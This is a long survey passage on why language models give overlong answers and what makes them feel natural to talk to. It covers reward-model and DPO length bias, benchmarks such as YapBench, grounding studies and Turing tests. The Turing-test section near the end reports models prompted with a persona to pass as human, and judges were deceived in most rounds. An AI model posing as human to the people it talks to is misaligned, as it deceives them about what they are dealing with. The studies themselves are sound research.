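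The older bias towards longer answers also appeared in speech. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models as judges of spoken answers, and when people had rated two answers equally good, every model tended to prefer the longer one. These ties made up only about a fifth of the data, so the bias hardly changed how the systems ranked. It could do more harm in training, because RLHF can magnify a small preference.

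### Training without a reward model

DPO lengthens answers too, as Lambert's example suggested. Park and colleagues used DPO to train one small model on Anthropic's dialogues and another on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred texts in these datasets were about 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller $\beta$ made them longer still, as one would expect from the ratio $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

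DPO's mathematics may be part of the cause. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that the method is sensitive to length. DPO works with the probability of a whole answer, which is a product with one factor for each token, so training has more factors to change in a long answer. A corrected version shortened answers by 10% to 40% and performed better.

Some of the added length seems to come with better answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested three sizes of Tülu 2, an earlier relative of the model in Lambert's example. DPO lengthened its answers by 39% to 45% and raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4. When Hu and colleagues compared the answers only with others of similar length, between 68% and 84% of the rise remained.

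### Writing more when unsure

*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) studies a habit much like InstructGPT's hedging and calls it verbosity compensation. A model does this when it has been told to be concise but gives a reply that could be shortened without losing information. The paper compares this to the way people hesitate when they are unsure.

They gave 14 models questions that have very short correct answers, and told them to use a single phrase if possible. Any reply of more than three tokens counted as verbose. The wordy replies that were wrong or incomplete fell into five types:

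- **Ambiguity:** asked for the size of a dataset, one model replied "It is very large". The answer was 3029.
- **Repeating the question:** asked which of two plant genera has more species, a model wrote a whole sentence where the name would have done, and picked the wrong genus.
- **Listing:** asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, a model offered "Pig, donkey, rabbit". The answer was bunny costumes.
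- **Extra detail:** a model that had to name a record-holding runner added a time, and named the wrong man.
- **Extra formatting:** a model put its answer in unnecessary quotation marks.

Every model gave some verbose replies on every dataset. GPT-4o did so for 29% of the questions on average, and for half of those about books and film scripts. Across all the models, verbose replies scored 12 percentage points lower on recall than concise ones. Recall is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply, so if anything it favours longer replies, which have more chances to include the right word. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose verbose replies about books and scripts scored 9 points higher.

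Zhang and colleagues also measured uncertainty in four models, and all four were less certain when they wrote more. In the examples they examined, an uncertain model gave many possible first tokens a low probability each, and no informative word stood out. It then generated a safe opening, such as a repetition of the question, and needed more words to finish the sentence.

The link is a correlation, and difficult questions may cause both the wordiness and the mistakes. If so, shorter replies from the same model wouldn't be more accurate, though a long reply to a simple question would still be a useful warning sign. Zhang and colleagues used this sign to pass a question to a stronger model whenever a weaker one gave a verbose reply. With Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, this reduced the rate of verbose replies to 16%, compared with 29% for GPT-4o alone. All 14 models are from 2024 or earlier, and the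 three-token limit also counts replies as verbose when they are much less wordy than the 176-word answer about the bed.

Reward models may add to the problem by discouraging models from plainly admitting doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers and scored them with five reward models. All five scored wrong answers lower with the phrase than without it. When the correct answer began with the phrase, they were also more likely to rank a wrong answer above it, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such scores would teach a model to avoid brief admissions of doubt. It might then hide its doubts in extra detail, although neither study tested this.

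### Do longer answers win because they contain more?

Hu and colleagues argue that longer answers often win because they carry more information, and that judges are right to value it. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much new content the text adds given the question, so repeating a paragraph doesn't increase it.

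They tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite its answers in various ways and compare each version with the original. Answers tripled in length by repetition lost more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse. Detailed answers without such padding won 66% of comparisons, and concise ones won 16%. Human raters also preferred detail, choosing the detailed version 62% of the time and the concise version 11%.

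Together with the longest-of-eight test, these results show that judges don't simply count words. The 11% is also evidence against the assumption that people want short answers and that bad training data kept models from giving them. GPT-4 wrote the answers on both sides of the automatic comparisons and also judged them, but that doesn't explain why people made much the same choices.

This argument is limited because entropy measures how much information an answer contains, not whether anyone needs it. When one prompt in the study asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a reply of several hundred words, while people preferred a much shorter one. Raters also usually judge answers to someone else's question. They can't know which details that person already has, so extra information looks like a benefit even when the person who asked would have skipped it. The cook in the rice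 example would not have needed the warning about the toxin, but a rater would probably have given credit for it.

Hu and colleagues had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and every model scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. They call this length bias, but they also report that the detailed answers held more information, so the results don't show whether the higher scores reflect length or information. Separating the two would require pairs of answers that are equally correct and differ mainly in length.

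### From favouring length to penalizing it

Fein and colleagues tested reward models for length bias using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, a model wrote a correct solution averaging 171 words and an incorrect one averaging 184, then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. They checked how often each reward model ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one. Correctness doesn't depend on length, so an unbiased reward model should do equally well with the short and long versions.

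None of the five did. The oldest, a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, was biased toward long answers. It usually picked the correct solution when that solution was long, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a shorter, wrong solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

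A small deduction for padding would be reasonable, since a school mathematics problem doesn't need a 477-word solution. But the newer models sometimes deducted so much that they ranked a wrong answer first, and almost any user would be better off with a padded correct answer.

Fein and colleagues then tried to correct the bias without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, just before it calculates the score. They averaged these lists over the long correct solutions, did the same for the short ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. They removed it from every answer before scoring:

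$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The term $p^\top h$ measures how far the answer points in the verbose direction. Subtracting it stops verbosity from affecting the score, to the extent that this one direction captures verbosity. The correction works whether the model rewarded verbosity or penalized it.

The correction narrowed the gaps between long and short solutions without making the models less accurate on the short ones. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In the old DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length on that test fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The researchers also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, a common use of reward models. The choices were right 62.8% of the time after the correction, up from 62.1%. This small gain suggests that the correction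 hadn't removed much useful information along with the bias.

The main test used mathematics, where answers can be checked. The right length for an answer to an open question is much harder to judge, and Fein and colleagues built a new direction from ordinary chat prompts when they tested the method on such questions. They studied only open reward models. The reward models behind ChatGPT and Claude may favor longer or shorter answers, and outsiders can't run the same test on them.

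## How much longer than necessary are the answers of current models?

Outsiders can still measure the answers that ChatGPT and Claude write, but a word count alone doesn't show how much of an answer is unnecessary. The shortest of the three rice answers was also the most padded, and a count doesn't distinguish a long reply to a hard question from a long reply to an easy one. To measure the excess, a researcher first has to decide how much the question needed, most simply by writing an answer that would have been enough.

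### The shortest answer that would do

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote short answers to 304 English prompts and called the result YapBench. They chose three kinds of prompts that they thought called for a short reply.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Example | Sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear input | 60 | A row of smileys | "Could you clarify your question?" |
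| Single fact | 126 | "Who wrote 1984?" | "George Orwell" |
| One line of code | 118 | "Count lines in file.txt using wc" | `wc -l file.txt` |

Each sufficient answer is the shortest one that the researchers judged correct, clear and enough for a typical user. They shortened the answers in internal review, and rewrote or dropped prompts when they kept disagreeing about how much was enough.

A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond that answer:

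$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

$L$ is the length of the model's reply and $B$ is the length of the sufficient answer. Borisov and colleagues count characters because models divide text into tokens differently, and they ignore Markdown symbols. For "Who wrote 1984?", the sufficient answer is "George Orwell", so $B$ is 13 and a model that gives exactly that reply scores 0. "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25 characters and scores 12. "George Orwell wrote 1984, a dystopian novel published in 1949." has 62 and scores 49. "Orwell" also scores 0, because a reply gets no credit for being shorter than the sufficient answer.

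They then take the model's median score for each of the three kinds of prompt, so that a few very long replies don't dominate, and average the medians. GPT-3.5 Turbo's medians were 18, 36 and 14, so its overall score, or YapIndex, is 22.7. An index of 100 means roughly 17 unneeded words.

### From 23 characters to 1,427

The leaderboard has 76 entries for 62 models because Borisov and colleagues ran some models both with and without reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, ranked first. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, ranked last with 1,427 excess characters. The median entry had about 274 excess characters, or some 45 words.

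| Model | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
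| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 Fast have almost the same index, but they add length on different kinds of input. GPT-5 answered factual questions in close to the minimum length but wrote a short paragraph when the input made no sense. Grok 4.1 Fast kept its replies to unclear input short but elaborated when answering factual questions.

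The unnecessary text also takes different forms. When the prompt was only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow, a baseball player's shirt and the spider that bites Miles Morales. Asked for the Git command that displays a project's status, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave `git status`, then explained what it does, made up sample output and listed variants.

YapBench counts only the visible answer, and reasoning had no consistent effect on its length. The index scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed when the models reasoned first. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by half, from 426 to 215, and Qwen-Plus's tripled, from 267 to 800.

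Borisov and colleagues also plotted the index against release date for 57 models and found a mild upward trend, with a correlation of 0.21. They took this as a sign that unwanted text tends to increase over time. The evidence for this is weak, because release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation between models, and if there were no trend, 57 models would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 12% of the time.

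Comparing successive models from one developer is more informative. OpenAI's index rose from 51 for GPT-4 to 253 for GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 167 for GPT-4o, 101 for GPT-5 and 87 for GPT-5.2. Z.AI's fell from 1,427 to 931 to 66 over three versions of GLM. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) also found a drop at OpenAI, using multiple-choice questions. In one of its two scenarios, GPT-4.1's median first reply was 1,432 characters, and GPT-5's was between 184 and 385, shortest when the researchers allowed the most reasoning.

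The published YapBench results stop at models from December 2025, such as GPT-5.2. Borisov and colleagues maintain an online leaderboard for later releases.

### What a low score can hide

Borisov and colleagues did not include a correctness check in YapBench because almost any chat model can answer its questions. "Aldous Huxley" would therefore get a perfect score as an answer to "Who wrote 1984?", since it has 13 characters, the same as "George Orwell". Models probably do answer the questions correctly, but the text they add afterwards is less likely to be correct. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then wrongly added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger. YapBench counts that sentence as surplus text but not as a mistake.

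An empty reply would score 0 on every prompt, and the benchmark has no questions that deserve a long answer, so it doesn't penalize models for saying too little. A developer who trained only for a low index could end up with a model that is curt about everything. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts for which detail is useful, as a control.

GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks first only because of the unclear prompts, such as bare digits and strings of punctuation. These account for a third of the index but presumably a much smaller share of what people send. Without them, the other two medians average 25 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 15 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 would rank first. The well-known result that a 2023 model beats its successors at brevity therefore mostly reflects how models react to input that isn't a question.

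The benchmark also tests models rather than the products built on them. Borisov and colleagues used no system prompt when they sent each prompt through OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to many developers' models. This kind of test can't detect changes made by rewriting a product's system prompt, which is how OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026.

Each prompt also has no conversation before it. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), models' first attempts at an answer averaged 86 characters when they received a question in pieces over several turns, compared with 18 when they received the same question in a single turn. Later attempts became shorter, but a single-turn test could still understate how much models write when they have only part of a question.

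Borisov and colleagues agreed among themselves on what counts as a sufficient answer. Few people would object to their judgment on who wrote *1984* or what the capital of Australia is, but "Who discovered penicillin?" is harder. DeepSeek V3.2 answered with several hundred words under headings, which is far too much, though a student might well want its point that Howard Florey and Ernst Chain turned Alexander Fleming's discovery into a usable drug. One of the published coding examples is a line of Java with no request attached. That may be a misprint, but if a person really sent it, it would be reasonable to guess that they wanted an explanation.

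YapBench is good evidence of whether a model in everyday use stops once it has answered a simple question, but it can't measure how much of a travel plan or medical advice is unnecessary.

### Measuring without a reference answer

Writing a sufficient answer for every prompt takes work, and nobody can do it in advance for a live conversation. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, built a measure that doesn't need one. They call an answer concise if you can't remove any words without harming its meaning or accuracy. To test this, a language model shortens the answer in three ways: it summarizes it in new words, picks out the most relevant sentences, and deletes every word that it can from the original. A further check asks whether each version keeps the meaning and all the names and dates. The score is the average share of the original length that is left:

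$$\text{ConCISE} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{|AS|}{|A|} + \frac{|ES|}{|A|} + \frac{|RW|}{|A|}\right)$$

$|A|$ is the number of words in the answer, and $|AS|$, $|ES|$ and $|RW|$ are the lengths of the three shortened versions. (The paper describes the last three as differences in length, but then a high score would mean a wordy answer, which doesn't fit its results.) A score near 1 means there was little to cut. If all three shortened versions of the roundabout rice answer were "Freezing generally works", it would score 3/17, or about 0.18.

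ConCISE and YapBench can give different results for the same reply. YapBench counts 49 of the 62 characters in the answer about Orwell as excess. ConCISE would probably remove little, because cutting the unrequested genre and date would change the answer's meaning. ConCISE is therefore better at detecting roundabout phrasing than unrequested facts, which made up much of the surplus in the YapBench examples.

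Ghafari and colleagues tested ConCISE on answers about 50 Wikipedia pages and on versions of those answers padded using GPT-4o. Three people rated how concise the answers were. The rank correlation between ConCISE and their ratings was 0.63 when GPT-4o did the shortening and 0.47 when Mistral Large 2 did, so the score depends partly on which model shortens the answers. Asking a GPT model to rate conciseness from 0 to 10 gave scores with no clear relation to the human ratings. When people chose the more concise of two answers, ConCISE matched their choice at least 90% of the time, while a GPT model asked directly matched it 39% of the time.

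The paper reports no comparison with a plain word count. Counting words would probably have identified many of the padded versions too, because GPT-4o had instructions to make them "notably longer". Ghafari and colleagues, who work at an Australian bank, point out that some text that looks redundant has to stay, such as disclosures that financial regulators require.

### Lengths in real conversations

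Typical replies in people's own conversations are much longer than typical replies to YapBench's prompts. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to do everyday tasks of their choice with one of 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants didn't know which model they were using. The median user message was 13 tokens long and the median reply was 561 tokens, or very roughly 400 words. Replies ranged from almost nothing to well over 2,000 tokens at every point in the conversation.

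The figure of 561 tokens doesn't show how much of the length was unnecessary. However, participants also wrote private notes on the replies, which sometimes show what they had needed. One participant, who was 180 cm tall and weighed 110 kg, asked for a three-day training plan.

The model supplied the plan the user had asked for, along with advice on nutrition, supplements, cardio and recovery, in about 1,200 words. The user said they had wanted only the plan. Their next message asked for a five-day diet, so they did care about nutrition. But it also mentioned that they were lactose intolerant and disliked eggs, which the model couldn't have known when it gave its advice. This exchange doesn't show whether users in general mind such extras.

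Length also varies between products, but their ranking differs between studies. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found a median first reply of 191 words from Claude, 151 from ChatGPT and 87 from Gemini. In earlier results from YapBench, Gemini 3 Pro was wordier than Claude Opus 4.5. Either the task or the model version could explain the reversal.

In an older collection of conversations, the length of replies revealed little about whether they met users' requests. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. ChatGPT's replies averaged 1,230 tokens, Claude's 576 and Perplexity's 573. A language model judged how many of the users' requests each product had fully met. Claude had the highest share, 88%, and Perplexity the lowest, 67%, although their replies were almost the same length. This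 isn't a fair comparison of the two products, because people bring different requests to each and may share unusual conversations more often than ordinary ones.

The same model can be brief in one setting and very long in another. GPT-5.6 Sol used 120 words in OpenAI's bicycle conversation. In August 2026, *LifeSearch* (2026) gave it research tasks that call for a full report, and its answers averaged 23,679 characters, or nearly 4,000 words. Claude Opus 5 averaged about half that. The test included two versions each of Claude Opus, GLM and Hy, and the newer version of each wrote 21% to 62% more. The longer reports may contain more that the reader needs, and nobody can say how much of the increase is padding without a reference to compare them with.

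One fixed reference per task may not suit such requests. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models on the same tasks with different simulated users, each with a private list of needs. One traveller may want detailed comparisons and another a clear recommendation, so an answer that is sufficient for one is too long or too short for the other. Models that did well on the tasks did not necessarily meet the users' needs.

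## What makes a model feel natural to talk to?

A reply feels natural to the extent that it fits the conversation the way users expect from a competent speaker. Length is only one part of this. A good travel agent would ask about the budget if a customer hadn't mentioned one, answer in ordinary sentences, use the customer's own words, and stop when the question was settled. Researchers have mostly studied these habits one at a time, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

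### Wording

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) tested how closely models could imitate human prose. They gave each model about 500 words from each of 8,290 English texts, ranging from academic articles to podcast transcripts and television scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the result with what the human author had written next, using 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

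GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as the human authors did, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. It used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, and "tapestry" in 23% of its texts. None of these usages is a mistake, but the models used such words in almost every genre. "The camaraderie was palpable" might pass in a novel, but it is strange in a news report.

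Post-training seems to cause much of the difference. Llama 3's base models used most features at close to human rates, while its instruction-tuned models, which add post-training, differed much more from humans. A simple statistical classifier distinguished the tuned models' texts from human ones more than 90% of the time, but the base models' texts only about 75% of the time. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. The test favours base models somewhat, because it has models continue a document, which is what pretraining teaches.

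Those models date from 2024, but later studies found similar habits. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compared two generations of models with articles from the New York Times. The newer, instruction-tuned models used less varied grammar and especially less varied vocabulary than the older ones. The older models had not been instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of age. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also reports a smaller vocabulary and more repetition of stock phrases. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the text from the models it tested and 870 times in its large collection of human writing.

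The change most relevant to conversation may be the loss of "I" and "you". *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with a model had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, with 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% even when asked for minimal edits. Human editors rarely changed the rate of any part of speech by more than 5%.

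Differences from human writing aren't necessarily faults, so it helps to know which ones bother readers. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people, including writers, linguists and computer scientists, what made them call a text "slop", a popular word for low-quality machine writing. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, they used the answers to define seven kinds of problem. Three professional copy-editors then marked these problems in news articles and short answers to search questions.

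The editors barely agreed on which texts were slop overall. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, each pair scored between -0.12 and 0.11. They agreed much more on which passages had problems, and between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with another's. Irrelevant material, low information density and an unsuitable tone best predicted whether a text was labelled slop. In the short answers, factual errors and repetitive or formulaic structure mattered most.

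This evidence suggests that removing words like "tapestry" from a model's vocabulary would do little for its readers, whose main complaint was that the text contained too little information they needed. It would also be hard to rely on an LLM judge to identify slop. GPT-5 had the same guide as the editors but labelled only 8% of the texts as slop, compared with the editors' 34%, and its labels agreed with theirs no better than chance.

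### Layout

In conversation, people mostly write sentences and keep lists for things that naturally come as lists, such as ingredients. Shaib and colleagues mention list-form replies as one of the habits that social media users associate with slop, but their own category for structure covers repetition and formulaic phrasing, not bullets. Reinhart and colleagues compared running prose, not formatting. The case against heavy formatting therefore rests more on developers' decisions, such as OpenAI's cuts to emoji and bullets, than on measurements of how natural readers find it.

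There is also a practical argument, which is that sentences show how facts are connected. The warm rice answer told the cook to cool the rice within an hour *because* bacteria can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Suppose a model turned it into four bullets:

- Cool within an hour
- Toxin risk
- Freeze in a sealed bag
- Reheat until steaming

Every bullet is accurate, but a reader could easily think the last step deals with the toxin. Someone explaining this aloud would naturally say "because."

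Formatting feels unnatural when a model uses it regardless of the occasion. Bullets are better than prose for someone following a recipe, and a table is better for comparing six phones. Emoji suit a chat with a friend but not a reply about a funeral.

### Taking turns

Linguists use "grounding" to mean what speakers do to make sure they understand each other. Speakers ask what the other person meant, show that they have understood, and ask follow-up questions that build on what they just heard.

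*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used 300 human conversations to compare GPT-3.5's messages with people's, 100 each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. At each point where the supporter, teacher or persuader had spoken, GPT-3.5 wrote its own message from the same history. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely to contain an act that builds shared understanding, such as asking a follow-up question or asking for clarification. In the emotional support conversations, 28% of the human supporters' messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 11% of the model's. The supporters asked for clarification in 3% of their messages and the model never did.

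The researchers then looked for the cause by training Mistral 7B in stages. Supervised fine-tuning did not clearly change how closely the model's grounding matched the human supporters', but the match worsened as DPO went on. A likely reason is that the preference data favored answers without questions. In UltraFeedback, the dataset they used, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A judge who sees only one reply from each model will tend to choose the one that answers, because the benefit of a good question comes a turn later.

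Asking more questions does not solve the problem by itself. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to use follow-ups, it asked them in 42% of its messages. This was far more often than the human supporters did, and mostly at points where the supporters had not asked any. Similarly, a model trained with DPO used acknowledgements such as "I see" more often than before training, but its timing matched people's less closely.

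*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat to MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person plays an automated assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, after the researchers had checked its labels against their own.

| | Chat model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
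| Assistant's replies that go well beyond the request | 45% | 5% |
| Assistant's replies that ask for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User's messages that ask for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User's messages that correct or reword something | 23% | 7% |

The paper's best-known result, that models ask for clarification a third as often as humans, compares models with their own users, who have long replies to ask about. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ asked for clarification about as rarely as the models did, but differed from them in how much they volunteered. This second comparison is rough, because MultiWOZ users had set tasks while ChatGPT's users could ask for anything.

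Misunderstandings also tended to come one after another. In about 12% of opening messages in the ChatGPT logs, users tried to fix a misunderstanding, such as by rewording a request from an earlier session. After one such message, their next message was also an attempted fix 30% of the time.

The researchers built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests, from the ChatGPT logs. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and o3-mini, did almost perfectly on requests that needed no question. On the others, they asked a suitable question about 2% of the time. That figure probably makes the models look worse than they were, because a small model chose the test items by predicting which requests would lead to trouble, and its predictions were only modestly better than guessing. The requests labelled as needing a question include "I need to remove a heart", which certainly does, but also "What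 causes tailbone pain?", where most people would expect the answer to list some causes.

Whether a model should ask a clarifying question or guess what the user means depends partly on how long its answer will be. Suppose a question takes up 15 seconds of the user's time. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word answer takes 100 seconds to read, and that time is wasted if the model guessed wrong. The model should then ask whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above 15%. A 60-word answer takes only 15 seconds to read, so even a wrong guess wastes no more time than asking. Except where acting on a wrong answer is dangerous, a model that keeps its answers short needs to ask fewer questions.

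Taking turns also means not repeating what has already been said. Models often acknowledge a request by repeating it ("I can help you write a story"), and the 2025 study found that they did so more than people. GPT-5.5 Instant's second forecast for the cyclist was a longer repetition of the same kind.

### Matching the other speaker

People who talk to each other start to use more similar words, mostly without noticing, which linguists call convergence. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) studied convergence by having 16 models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday conversations written for language learners. The researchers compared each reply with the message before it on length, the mix of function words (such as "the", "but" and "not"), names in common, and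 the proportion of new words.

The 16 models and three collections gave 48 combinations. In 38 of them, the models reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the original human speakers had. In 30, they matched the length of the previous message more closely than people did, and in 17 they repeated more names. Instruction-tuned models generally matched less than base models, which often brought them closer to human behaviour. The exception was names, which the tuned models repeated too much.

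The result for length does not carry over to chat products, because the researchers capped replies at 40 tokens. They scored the match in length as

$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the two messages. Equal lengths score 1. A message and a reply of the median lengths in *ThoughtTrace*, 13 and 561 tokens, would score less than 0.05.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, turned to real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. The measure this time was how much likelier one side is to use a word, or a type of word, just after the other side has used it:

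$$\text{Conv}(B \to A, t) = P(b^t = 1 \mid a^t = 1) - P(b^t = 1)$$

Here $t$ is the feature, such as the noun "recipe". The first term is the probability that $B$'s reply contains $t$ when $A$'s message did, and the second is the probability that any reply of $B$'s contains $t$. If a model used "recipe" in 10% of all its replies but in 60% of its replies to messages that contained the word, the score would be 0.5.

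| | Common nouns | Function words | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, towards its users | 0.442 | 0.068 | 0.213 |
| Users, towards ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 | 0.081 |
| People, in everyday dialogues | 0.132 | 0.036 | -0.005 |

In English, ChatGPT matched its users' nouns about three times as strongly as they matched its nouns. For function words, the ratio was about two to one. The same imbalance appeared in all eight languages, though the human dialogues were only in English. The ChatGPT models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the figures may not hold for current products.

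The high score for nouns is not good evidence of rapport. A reply of several hundred words has many more chances to repeat "recipe" than a one-line reply, in which a person would probably say "it". Some of the excess may come from restating the question, which also makes replies indirect. People match each other's language partly to get on with each other, whereas Blevins and colleagues suspect that models do it because pretraining teaches them to continue any text in a consistent style.

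A model that copied its users more fully would also copy how politely they write. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared customers' messages to a company's human agents with messages to its chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The messages did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were. Zhang and Yu also describe the messages to chatbots as shorter, but length was not one of the six qualities rated.

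People therefore seem to drop the courtesies with a chatbot but still give it the information it needs. This fits with Blevins's finding that they match ChatGPT's words about as much as another person's, because someone can be blunt and still pick up the other side's vocabulary. If a customer in a hurry sends a hotel receptionist the message "paris next month. flights hotels?", the natural reply is short but still polite and grammatical.

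### Fitting the reply to its purpose

The receptionist knows what to copy because they know what the customer is trying to do. The philosopher Paul Grice built a theory of conversation on this idea in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He argued that people interpret each other on the assumption that both are contributing to a shared purpose, and he divided what they expect of each other into four maxims:

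- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

In an English lesson from the 2023 grounding study, a student said they were the leader of their class, and that this was like being the president or mayor. The teacher replied, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5's version of the reply began, "That's great to hear! Being the leader of your class is a big responsibility".

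The model's reply does well on manner because it is clear and easy to read. It is mostly sound on quality, since class leaders do have responsibilities, although "great to hear" claims a pleasure that a program may not feel. It fails on quantity because it tells the student something they already know and leaves out the English term they were looking for. It also fails on relation, because it talks about class leaders when the student was trying to find the right words in a language lesson. In five words, the teacher supplies the term and checks that it is the right one.

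If the student had been telling a friend the news, "That's great to hear!" would have been a good start. Applying the maxims to a reply requires knowing what the conversation is for.

Grice's theory also explains a less obvious problem with saying too much. Listeners assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. If a friend who knows you are cycling to the beach mentions rip currents, you infer that they think you might swim and that the currents are dangerous today. A reader who has learned that a model adds several extra facts to every reply has no reason to draw that inference, so they pay no more attention to an important warning than to the other facts.

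How much a model should say also depends on whether the user is reading or listening. A reader can skip a paragraph or go back to a figure, but a listener has to hear the words in order and remember them. At 150 words a minute, a typical speaking rate, GPT-5.5 Instant's first reply about the bicycle ride would take 71 seconds to hear, and GPT-5.6 Sol's would take 28. A 400-word reply would take more than two and a half minutes. Headings and tables have no direct equivalent in speech. But a spoken reply may need to repeat an important number that a written one can give once.

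### Does natural mean human-like?

Comparisons with human speakers make sense only if users want a model to resemble one. The most direct test of resemblance is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a program and tries to identify the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 rounds of this test with students and paid volunteers. In each round, the judge talked to both at once for up to five minutes.

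| | Judges chose the program, with a persona | Judges chose the program, without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |

Every model had instructions to convince the judge that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the persona, GPT-4.5 went from losing most of its games to winning nearly three-quarters of them, though its knowledge and abilities were the same. GPT-4o without a persona did about as well as ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which won 23% of its games.

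*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used an easier version of the test, in which judges spoke to one partner at a time. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of conversations, compared with 67% for real people.

The judges in the 2025 test based their decisions mostly on manner. Linguistic style was the most common kind of reason (27%), followed by how the conversation flowed (23%). Some judges decided a partner was human because it had made a typing error or didn't know something. Such flaws are reasonable clues for telling a person from a machine, but users don't want them in an assistant. A model that poses as a shy teenager and is vague about the facts may be very convincing as a person, but it wouldn't be useful to someone who needs help with a tax return.

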